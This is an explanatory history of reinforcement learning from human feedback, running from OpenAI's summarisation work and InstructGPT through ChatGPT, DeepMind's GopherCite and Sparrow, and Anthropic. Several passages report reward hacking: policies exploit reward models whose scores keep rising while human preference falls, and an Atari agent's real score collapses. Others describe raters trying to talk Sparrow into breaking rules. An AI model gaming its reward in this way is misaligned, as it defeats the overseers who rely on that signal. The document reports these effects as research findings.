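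These results are more believable than the previous year's 96 percent, mainly because of how the team treated its labellers. The researchers did many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few early labellers before writing the instructions. They then hired people through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and paid them by the hour so that nobody earned more by rushing. New labellers went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the labellers who performed worst. It thanked 36 contractors by name, compared with four in 2017.

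Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what they understood from each without seeing the post. This exposed ambiguities they would have missed after reading it. On the comparisons that the researchers labelled most, labellers agreed with a researcher 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The remaining disagreement came largely from the task itself. In one post, a woman whose mother had left when she was 14 wrote that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary gave the gist but included a doubt she had not expressed. The other was accurate but left out most of the story. Four labellers chose the first and three the second.

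Despite careful labelling, the reward model became unreliable when policies were optimised too far against it. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of it, with progressively weaker penalties. Lowering β from 0.10 to 0.05 let the policy move about five times as far from its starting point, as measured by the divergence. As the policies moved further away, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the reward model kept predicting improvement. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The final reward model also rewarded length more than people did, and when it compared a post's title with the same title written twice, it scored the repeated version higher about 40 percent of the time.

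The main weakness in the evidence is the lack of a fair comparison with imitation. Labellers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries for the team, while the imitating models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written quickly and for free. Paying the same labellers to write excellent summaries for the models to imitate might have narrowed the difference in performance, but the team considered this too expensive to test. The experiment therefore shows that human feedback beats imitation of ordinary writing, but not how much it adds to imitation of very good writing.

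### What an outside grantee could have bought

| Input | For the 2019 experiments | For the 2020 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 in August 2019 | OpenAI had not released its 6.7-billion-parameter model; Google had released T5, a different design with up to 11 billion parameters |
| Labelling | For sale from Scale AI | For sale from Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge, but researchers had to train and supervise the workers |
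| Processors | For rent | For rent; the final training of the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, or one graphics processor's work for 320 days |
| Training software | OpenAI published a limited version afterwards, for a 124-million-parameter model | Built by the team on OpenAI's own infrastructure |
| Experienced colleagues | Available to hire in principle, already together at OpenAI | The same |

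Groups outside OpenAI could also apply the method to text in 2019. A well-funded outsider could have bought most of what the work required, and a group led by Florian Böhm did something similar at the same time. According to Stiennon and colleagues, Böhm's group learned a reward from 2,500 human ratings of news summaries, then trained a policy whose summaries people preferred to those of a policy trained on ROUGE, the standard automatic measure. OpenAI had larger models and far more human judgments.

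The 2020 project would have been harder to fund. At $3 an hour, roughly what cloud companies charged for a suitable processor, 320 GPU-days come to about $23,000. If the labellers worked 5,000 hours at $15 an hour, they cost another $75,000. OpenAI published neither figure, but a total of about $98,000 would have exceeded Christiano's 2015 grant, though many larger grants could have covered it. This estimate leaves out failed runs, the pay of a team that had seven members by late 2020, and the cost of the language model. Training a model of that size on up to 300 billion tokens probably took at least ten times as much processing as the final round of human feedback.

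An outsider might have started from T5, but would have had to make reinforcement learning work on an unfamiliar model of that size. The Reflection team could ask the people who had built its models for help. The acknowledgements in the team's paper credit four colleagues with training and evaluating the language models, including Tom Brown, who had worked on the 2017 experiment and since returned from Google. Another colleague wrote fast GPU code, and at least six more maintained the computing infrastructure. No grantee could have hired all of them for one project on summaries, but OpenAI already employed them to build GPT-3.

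Larger reward models also gave better feedback. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons made the reward model about 1.1 percentage points more accurate at predicting people's choices, while doubling the model's size added about 1.8 points. Researchers could readily pay for more comparisons with a grant, but larger models came from a few companies.

Neither paper's acknowledgements mention a grant. In 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, more than thirty times what Open Philanthropy had given.

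## InstructGPT and the step into a product, 2020 to 2022

After the 2020 summarisation project, some of Christiano's team began applying the method to the models that OpenAI sold. Ryan Lowe, who had worked on the project, came to lead this work, which grew into a separate team. Others on the original team pursued the older idea of amplification, on tasks that a person can't easily judge alone, such as summarising whole books. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike took over.

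The work continued under new team leads, Lowe and Leike. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described the resulting models, which OpenAI called InstructGPT. Four of the paper's 20 authors had been among the nine on the summarisation paper. One was Christiano, credited as a primary author for work he did before leaving for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

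### What the customers supplied

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API (application programming interface), which let customers' programs send text to the model and get a continuation back. The largest version of GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. It was a base model, so it continued a request as a web page might and didn't always carry it out. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike gave the example of asking for an explanation of the Moon landing for a six-year-old, to which GPT-3 might respond by bringing up gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

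Customers could get better answers from GPT-3 by writing an elaborate prompt with several worked examples. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that people at OpenAI wanted models to be easier to prompt, so that a plain question would get an answer instead of more questions. OpenAI now had a commercial reason to care about this, because its customers were struggling with the prompts.

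The team also learned from the API what people wanted from a language model. Labellers sorted the customers' prompts into ten kinds of use. Generating text, such as a story or an advertisement, made up 45.6 percent, open questions 12.4 percent and brainstorming 11.2 percent. Summarisation, which had taken up most of the team's previous two papers, made up 4.2 percent.

At first the team could not get enough suitable prompts, because customers seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions, which it was unlikely to follow. So the team asked labellers to invent instructions, some based on what people had said in their applications to use the API. It trained a first model on labellers' answers to these and released it to customers in beta in January 2021. Customers then wrote real instructions for it, and the team used those to train later models.

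These prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try the models. OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. The team left out data from customers' finished products, took no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer, and removed personal details from the training prompts. It tested the models on prompts from customers whose text it had not used in training.

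### Demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning

The training followed the 2020 project in outline, with a much wider range of tasks.

| Training data | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Total | What people did with each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | Wrote a good answer |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | Ranked between four and nine answers from the models |
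| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing; the reward model scored the answers |

The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to do the labelling. Some prompts touched on sensitive subjects, so they chose people who did well on a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers looked for about 75 percent agreement with their own flags and rankings.

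The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers labellers had written as demonstrations, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model already tried to follow instructions, and it produced most of the answers that labellers then ranked.

Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons. Someone who ranks K answers has compared every pair of them, which makes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, or 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,207 rankings therefore contained between about 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, before the team discarded ties. The 2020 project had used 64,832 comparisons.

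The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the loss for a ranking is the average over its pairs of

−ln σ(r<sub>better</sub> − r<sub>worse</sub>)

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). This is the formula from the 2017 experiment in another form, without the allowance for random mistakes. Suppose a labeller ranks four answers A, B, C and D from best to worst, and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 0.5 and −1.

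| Pair | Difference in score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.313 |
| A over C | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| A over D | 3 | 0.049 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| B over D | 2 | 0.127 |
| C over D | 1.5 | 0.201 |

The average is 0.228. All six pairs are in the right order, but B and C have close scores, so that pair adds the most to the loss. Training therefore mainly moves those two scores apart.

The pairs in a ranking are not independent. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. When the team first shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model trained on the same answers repeatedly and overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training examples too closely and predicted new ones badly. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in a single step. This was also faster, because the model had to process each answer only once instead of eight times.

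The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy it scored had 175 billion. A larger reward model might have predicted the labellers' choices better, but its training was less stable, and using it would have greatly increased the computing needed for the last step.

In the reinforcement learning step, the policy produced 256,000 answers to customers' prompts, about eight per prompt. As in the summarisation work, the team trained the policy with Schulman's proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and used a penalty to keep it close to the model it started from.

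This training made the model worse at some things that GPT-3 did well, such as answering questions about a passage and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues called the loss an alignment tax, and worried that developers would not adopt a technique with a high one. Strengthening the penalty did not cure it. What helped more was to go on training the policy on GPT-3's original text at the same time, so that it maximised

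average of [r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))] + γ × average of ln π(z)

The first part is the same reward and penalty as before, except that ρ now stands for the model trained on demonstrations. In the second part, z is a passage from GPT-3's original training data, and π(z) is the probability the policy gives it. The team set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight passages for every answer. Adding the second part removed most of the loss in performance, though the model still did worse than GPT-3 at translation and on two reading tests.

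### What labellers preferred

In the best-known result, labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time.

Some of that margin came from GPT-3's difficulty in recognising an instruction, so the researchers also gave it a prompt with examples of the behaviour they wanted. Two of them spent an hour each looking for the best such prompt, and they used the one whose outputs the reward model scored highest. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71 percent of the time. Customers had written the test prompts for an earlier version of InstructGPT, which might also have favoured it, but the results barely changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. A second group of labellers, who had produced none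 of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of its own labellers.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. InstructGPT won about 73 percent of comparisons with a model of the same size that had learned only from demonstrations. But the rankings covered 2.6 times as many prompts as the demonstrations, and customers supplied four fifths of the ranking prompts, compared with about a ninth of the demonstration prompts. InstructGPT therefore learned from more human judgment, on more realistic requests, as well as through a different kind of training. The 2020 paper had left a similar question open, and Ouyang and colleagues did not pay for an equal amount of demonstration data to settle it.

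The InstructGPT experiments also showed that the choice of training tasks mattered. Other researchers had already trained language models to follow instructions using FLAN and T0, two collections of academic test tasks with instructions attached. OpenAI trained a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred these models' answers to those of the model trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations only 30 percent of the time for FLAN and 27 percent for T0. Academic tasks tend to have answers that a program can check, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

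This is some evidence that access to users helped the research, because it let OpenAI see what people asked for. However, labellers wrote most of the prompts in the demonstrations, so an outsider with a good list of uses might have done nearly as well. Most of the customer prompts went into the rankings and the reinforcement learning, and nobody measured what difference they made there.

### Truthfulness, bias and whose preferences

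On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Its improvement on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite a model to repeat common falsehoods, is less clear. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. When they discussed the human ratings, they called the gains small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The more modest description is safer, because they also thanked two colleagues for pointing out that the automatic scores exaggerated the improvement.

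InstructGPT wrote about 25 percent less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. The advantage disappeared without that request, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more of it than GPT-3. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. Training had mostly made the model better at following instructions, and the researchers thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually followed them even when this could do harm. They had told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, and to put truth and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

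Some of InstructGPT's faults seemed to come from its training. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. The researchers suspected that this came from telling labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. Few of the training prompts contained a false premise, so it had little chance to learn to object to one.

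Christiano's essays had usually imagined a system that would predict one overseer's considered judgment, but InstructGPT learned from a group of labellers following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues described the result as alignment with that particular group rather than with human values in general. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, and about three quarters were under 35. Labellers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. To save money, the team had only one person judge most comparisons, so it often could not tell which ones labellers would have disagreed about.

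The researchers and customers influenced the model as well as the labellers. The researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room, and the customers determined which requests the model practised on. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, so the customers leaned towards OpenAI's own networks and weren't typical users. They were also often companies building products for other people. A company might want its users to spend as long as possible on its site, for example, which isn't necessarily what the users want.

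### What the feedback cost in computing

Ouyang and colleagues reported the computing used for each stage in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹.

| Stage, for the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Operations | Share of GPT-3's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 on text | 3,640 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100% |
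| Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations | 4.9 | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1.65% |

Together the two kinds of fine-tuning took 64.9 petaflop/s-days, or 1.8 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3. The table leaves out the reward model and any experimental runs, but Ouyang and colleagues wrote that even with those and the cost of collecting the data, the total was a fraction of what OpenAI had spent training GPT-3. Since labellers preferred a fine-tuned model to one a hundred times larger, they concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing more in alignment was better than training larger models.

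Suppose someone outside the company rented processors for $3 an hour each, and each sustained a tenth of a petaflop per second. The reinforcement learning would take 600 processor-days and cost about $43,000, which Christiano's 2015 grant would just have covered. Training GPT-3 would take 36,400 processor-days and cost about $2.6 million, more than the largest of the 37 grants in the 2015 programme but less than a tenth of what Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI. These rough estimates exclude failed runs and the salaries of people who knew how to train such a model.

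Training on human feedback cost little because it started from a model that had already been trained. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Lowe and Leike wrote that the process "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting. They thought it could not teach the model much that was new, because it used under 2 percent of the computing and data that pretraining did. An outsider could rent processors and hire labellers, but could not have run this experiment on GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only as a service. They could have used a smaller model instead. The result with the 1.3-billion-parameter model suggests that a small model trained on good feedback could already have been more useful than GPT-3 for many requests, at least in the judgment of labellers.

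### What customers received in January 2022

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, after a year of testing with selected customers. OpenAI said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product.

OpenAI explained in a footnote to the announcement that the models on the API had learned from the same human feedback by a "similar but slightly different training method", but few readers noticed. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrected an earlier post that had blamed RLHF for the odd behaviour of one of these models. Its author had discussed the subject with dozens of people for months without anyone objecting. OpenAI then published an index of its models, which showed that the first two main versions of InstructGPT on the API, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, were trained with a method called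 FeedME. The models learned to imitate human demonstrations and answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7.

FeedME uses human judgments but needs no reinforcement learning. So from the beginning of 2022, paying customers were using models trained on human feedback, though not with quite the method in the paper. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because Leike said the highly rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, and some of those may have been trained with reinforcement learning. Text-davinci-003 was the first of the main API models that OpenAI listed as trained with PPO against a reward model. It was presumably the instruction-following model trained with reinforcement learning that Schulman recalled OpenAI releasing a little before ChatGPT.

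The delay suggests that a simpler way of using human judgments was good enough to sell, though it doesn't show that the two methods were equally good. OpenAI did not explain why it chose FeedME for its customers.

### ChatGPT

ChatGPT grew out of a different project, WebGPT, a system Schulman had worked on that answered questions with the help of a web browser. His team decided to make the next version conversational because people usually had follow-up questions and the system sometimes needed to ask what they meant. The team started from GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3 that finished training in early 2022, and worked on the assistant for most of that year. The browser became less important as the team found that the model could already answer many questions without it.

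OpenAI still used reinforcement learning mainly to train models to follow instructions, because those were the models it sold. When GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, OpenAI used its instruction-following system for the first fine-tuned versions, and Schulman said people forgot about chat for a while. His team kept working on chat and eventually combined the chat and instruction-following data.

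OpenAI (2022) said it trained ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, with the same methods as InstructGPT and slight differences in the data. Unlike January's API models, ChatGPT used the full method. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue. For the reward model, trainers talked to the chatbot, and OpenAI randomly selected some of its messages, generated alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then trained the policy with PPO and repeated the process several times.

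Manke, writing for UC Berkeley, credited Schulman with leading the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. OpenAI's acknowledgements name nearly 90 people, ten of whom, including Lowe and Leike, had also co-written the InstructGPT paper. Christiano, who had left OpenAI almost two years earlier, is not named. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI*, the product came from a small group of engineers, designers and researchers who took over a room with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and tried out ideas quickly. OpenAI had trained both GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT on a supercomputer hosted by Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

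Willison (2023) quoted an account in which OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

ChatGPT's makers were unsure why it became so popular. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Leike said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year and that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable. Schulman added that standard tests showed no great difference in ability. ChatGPT was free, though, and anyone could use it in a browser without writing a program and correct a bad answer by replying. OpenAI had never offered the earlier models to the general public in this way.

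Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that ChatGPT had learned to refuse many requests through training on human preferences. It also picked up the habit of opening with "As a language model trained by OpenAI" from this training. Nobody had written the phrase in, but raters ranked answers with it highly. Raters also liked long answers that looked thorough, which OpenAI gave as one reason ChatGPT was often too wordy. The reward model in the summarisation project had similarly favoured length.

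The chat format also seems to have improved the feedback. Schulman told Patel that completing text "in a nice or helpful way" was a badly defined task, which confused both the model and the labellers. Most people already had some idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so with chat, labellers knew better what to reward, and the model developed a more coherent personality. Liam Fedus, another of its developers, also thought the conversational data had made a big difference. The effects of the format and the feedback are therefore hard to separate, and OpenAI published no experiment that changed one while keeping the other fixed.

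Schulman estimated that someone outside OpenAI could have made something fairly close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning if they could fine-tune GPT-3.5. One round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because some of those answers may be beyond the model's ability to imitate perfectly. They would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers and then trained it on the edited versions, which he thought would look "a bit more like RL". He also thought that the instruction-following model released just before ChatGPT would have come decently close with a chat window added, though that earlier model was better at poetry and worse at facts and at recognising the limits of its knowledge.

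## How the method became practice at DeepMind and other laboratories

Three of the 2017 experiment's six authors worked at DeepMind, and its researchers continued to develop the method. They published a long-term plan for it in 2018, and in 2022 they applied it to two language systems, GopherCite and Sparrow. DeepMind had no public chatbot when ChatGPT came out.

### DeepMind's plan of 2018

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and five co-authors split the problem of getting an agent to do what its user intends into two parts. A reward model learns from the user's feedback what the agent should achieve, and a policy learns by reinforcement learning how to achieve it. When an agent misbehaves, researchers can then check whether it learned the wrong aim or pursued the right one badly. The learning algorithm also works out which early actions led to a good result, so the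 user doesn't have to.

The plan assumes that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough from feedback, and that judging a result is often easier than producing it. For example, finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once can take known methods an exponentially long time, but checking a given route is quick. Leike and his co-authors conceded that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer is as hard as giving it. They thought it would hold again if the user also wanted an explanation.

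Leike and his co-authors proposed recursive reward modelling for results that are too long or too technical for a person to judge. For example, a person training an agent to write a fantasy novel would take far too long to read and grade every draft. The person therefore first trains simpler agents to summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, then uses their help to judge the drafts and train the novel-writing agent. That agent might then help to judge something harder. They called this a form of Christiano's amplification, and it carries the same risk that mistakes build up from one agent to the next.

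In a 2018 Atari experiment, researchers trained a new agent against a fully trained reward model that they had stopped updating. The predicted score rose while the agent's real score in the game collapsed. Leike and his co-authors thought this kind of exploitation of the reward model was possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. They also set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow, and considered only the case of one agent with one user.

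By late 2018, DeepMind had the method and a plan much like Christiano's for extending it. DeepMind and OpenAI differed in what they applied the method to. DeepMind's plan listed natural language as one of ten approaches that might help, while Irving's team at OpenAI was already working almost entirely on language.

### GopherCite

Irving moved to DeepMind in 2019 and co-authored the papers on both 2022 projects. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, March 2022) described the earlier one, GopherCite, which started from Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite sends a question to Google Search, reads the resulting pages, and writes an answer with a word-for-word quotation that supports it.

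The quotations are partly meant to help the raters. A person comparing two confident answers about an unfamiliar subject may just pick the one that sounds better. A short quotation under each answer lets the rater check the claim without doing any research. Menick and colleagues asked raters whether each answer was plausible, whether the quotation was enough to show that all of it was true, and which answer they preferred. They kept only raters who agreed with the researchers' preferences on at least 85 percent of a test set. These raters produced 33,242 rated pairs for training the reward model, about half as many as OpenAI had used for its 2020 summaries.

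The training otherwise followed OpenAI's work on text. The system first learned to imitate answers that raters had approved, and was then trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers also had the system write up to 64 answers to a question and gave the user the one that the reward model scored highest. The table shows how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported by its quotation.

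| Training | Answer shown | Short factual questions | Questions asking for an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | First one written | 50% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning | First one written | 61% | 46% |
| Imitation | Best of 64 | 80% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning | Best of 64, or of 16 for explanations | 75% | 67% |

Each figure comes from about 120 questions and has a margin of error of six to eight points, so the difference between 80 and 75 percent means little. Choosing among many answers did help more than reinforcement learning, but it takes a lot of computation because the system has to write dozens of answers for every one it shows. The reward model also helped decide when not to answer. When GopherCite replied "I don't know" to the 30 percent of questions where its best answer scored lowest, its success rate on the rest rose to about 90 percent for factual questions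 and 80 percent for explanations.

Good quotations did not make GopherCite truthful. It showed no improvement on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, because a web page can support a false claim or describe a fictional world. Raters had judged whether the quotation supported the answer, so the system learned to provide quotations that did.

### Sparrow

DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* introduced the chatbot Sparrow on 22 September 2022, ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sparrow was built on Chinchilla, a newer DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. It could answer follow-up questions, and it determined when to search the web and show evidence.

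Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, collected two kinds of feedback. In one task, raters chose the best of several replies, as in earlier work. In the other, each rater received one of 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then recorded whether it had. Raters given the same short rule were looking for the same thing, whereas a vague instruction to look for harmful behaviour would have left each of them to decide what counted as harm.

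The two tasks produced separate reward models. One predicted which reply people would prefer, and the other estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule. Reinforcement learning used both scores together. Sparrow also wrote eight candidate replies to each message, four of them with evidence from the web, and showed the one with the highest value of

[exp(R) / (exp(R) + exp(R̄))] × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

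R is the reply's preference score, R̄ is the average preference score, and each p is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the n rules.

The formula penalizes replies that are likely to break a rule, but Sparrow can still choose them. Suppose R̄ is 0 and there are 23 rules. A safe reply with a preference score of 1 gets a total of 0.73. A more popular reply with a score of 2 would get 0.88 if it kept every rule. If it has only a 5 percent chance of keeping one of them, the second factor is 0.05^(1/23), or 0.88, and the total falls to 0.77, which is still higher than the safe reply's. Sparrow chooses the safe reply only when the chance of keeping that rule falls to about 1 percent, which lowers the popular reply's total to 0.72.

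When Sparrow gave evidence for an answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported 78 percent of the time. When they tried to make it break a rule, they succeeded 8 percent of the time. Glaese and colleagues also tested training on preferences alone, without the rules. People liked the replies much more, but the model broke more rules. One possible reason is that many of the raters who compared replies had never done the rule task, so they may have chosen rule-breaking replies without noticing.

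Sparrow did not improve on five rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. The researchers had gathered less data on these rules out of concern for the raters' well-being. The web also often supplied persuasive evidence for bad medical or financial claims. They wrote that the rules needed much expansion before real-world use.

### Why OpenAI released a chatbot first

Irving told VentureBeat at the time that DeepMind had not deployed Sparrow because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". Asked about commercial uses, he said DeepMind was not close to that point. He also thought its researchers should not be the only people deciding the rules.

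Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, gave a similar account after ChatGPT's success. He said in an interview with Fulterer (2023), *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*, that Google and DeepMind had systems like ChatGPT but had not released them for testing. Mistakes might not matter in a chatbot meant for entertainment, he said, but they would in medical advice. He had not expected ChatGPT to spread as it did. He also told Time that he would advise against "moving fast and breaking things". DeepMind was then considering a private test of Sparrow during 2023, but first wanted to do more work on features such as citing sources.

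The published results partly support caution as the reason DeepMind came second, though that explanation is a flattering one. Sparrow's developers had measured real faults in it, but ChatGPT had faults of the same kind and OpenAI released it anyway. The companies differed in how much imperfection they would accept in public, and Google had more to lose. Search Engine Land, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, described worries inside Google about safety, accuracy and missing sources. Google also feared worse relations with publishers, who would lose visitors if a chatbot summarised their pages.

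DeepMind may have lost time earlier on because of its leaders' scientific taste. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, quotes Mallaby's account of Hassabis and his colleagues disparaging OpenAI's work as brute force. The reviewer concluded that DeepMind underestimated the benefits of larger models around 2019 and fell behind for a while. Hassabis partly confirmed this to Fulterer, saying that his "research soul" was a bit disappointed by how inelegant the solution was. But he added that more data and computing gave the best results, and that DeepMind was building on them too. This could explain why DeepMind had no equivalent of the 2020 summarisation project, but it explains less about 2022, when DeepMind's Gopher model was larger than GPT-3.

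OpenAI also had customers, and it learned from their requests what people wanted from a language model. DeepMind tested Sparrow on 200 opening messages, half from a public collection of questions and half from conversations with paid raters. The test was enough to show that the method worked, but it couldn't show how many people wanted to use Sparrow.

In response to ChatGPT, Google announced a test launch of its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The announcement followed what Fortune (2023) called a reported "code red" inside the company. Bard ran on LaMDA, a model from another part of Google, rather than on DeepMind's Sparrow.

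### The people who moved, and Anthropic

By 2022, most of the laboratories using RLHF on large language models employed someone who had worked on it in its first years.

| Person | Early work on the method | Later moves |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Started OpenAI's team on language models | To DeepMind in 2019 |
| Jan Leike | Co-author at DeepMind in 2017, first author of the 2018 plan | To OpenAI by early 2021, to Anthropic in 2024 |
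| Dario Amodei | Co-author at OpenAI in 2017 | Co-founded Anthropic in 2021 |
| Tom Brown | Co-author at OpenAI in 2017, later first author of the GPT-3 paper | Co-founded Anthropic in 2021 |
| Paul Christiano | First author in 2017, then led OpenAI's work on summaries | To the Alignment Research Center in 2021 |

Anthropic is the clearest case of researchers taking the method with them to a new laboratory. Six of its founders had co-written the GPT-3 paper: Amodei, Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Ben Mann and Sam McCandlish. They knew how to train a large language model and how to use human feedback on it. All six also co-wrote the company's first paper on RLHF, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which came out in April, three months after OpenAI made InstructGPT its default.

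Bai and colleagues at Anthropic paid workers to hold open-ended conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters. At each turn the model produced two replies. Workers who were asking for help chose the more helpful one. Others tried to provoke the model, for instance by asking for help planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful one. This made the conversation more harmful as it went on, so the researchers could see how harmful it would get. OpenAI had given its labellers detailed instructions, but Anthropic mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

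The aims of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which reply people found less harmful, and vice versa. Training on both kinds of judgment largely solved this problem, especially in larger models. Anthropic also retrained its reward models and policies about once a week and gave the workers the new versions, which improved the models considerably. The weekly schedule was a compromise between collecting feedback continuously, which OpenAI had given up, and collecting it in large batches, which OpenAI had adopted instead.

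Another experiment showed how to detect a policy exploiting its reward model. The researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was learning to exploit errors specific to that model.

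InstructGPT had lost some of GPT-3's abilities in training. Bai and colleagues found such losses only in small models. Their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF on most of the tests they used. Their view that companies had little reason to deploy a model without RLHF was as much a commercial argument as a safety one.

### Laboratories that had only the papers

The method spread to Anthropic and DeepMind, but that does not show that a laboratory could have learned it by reading. Google's LaMDA and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 are a better test. Both came out in 2022 from companies with plenty of money and computing power, years after the 2017 experiment and the first results on text. According to Glaese and colleagues, neither project used reinforcement learning or trained on people's preferences between replies. LaMDA's raters labelled replies one at a time,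 and BlenderBot 3 collected a good-or-bad verdict on each turn, along with suggestions for a better reply. Human feedback was a common idea by then, but the combination of comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning was still concentrated in laboratories with people who had already used it.

Meta used the full method in Llama 2, released in July 2023. It trained the chat versions against two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, using more than a million comparisons of its own and some that OpenAI and Anthropic had published. None of the researchers in the table above co-wrote the Llama 2 paper, so a large company could adopt RLHF from papers and public data. But Meta did so eight months after ChatGPT had shown how valuable the result could be, so Llama 2 is weak evidence that the papers alone would have been enough. The technical information had been available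 for years, and it was mainly the incentive to use it that changed between BlenderBot 3 and Llama 2.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since replaced many of the human judgments in training. An early example is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), for which researchers wrote a list of principles and had a language model use them to decide which of two replies was less harmful. The reward model learned from the AI's comparisons, while people still made the comparisons about helpfulness. The rest of the procedure stayed the same. Using AI this way is close to Christiano's proposal that AI systems should help people judge.

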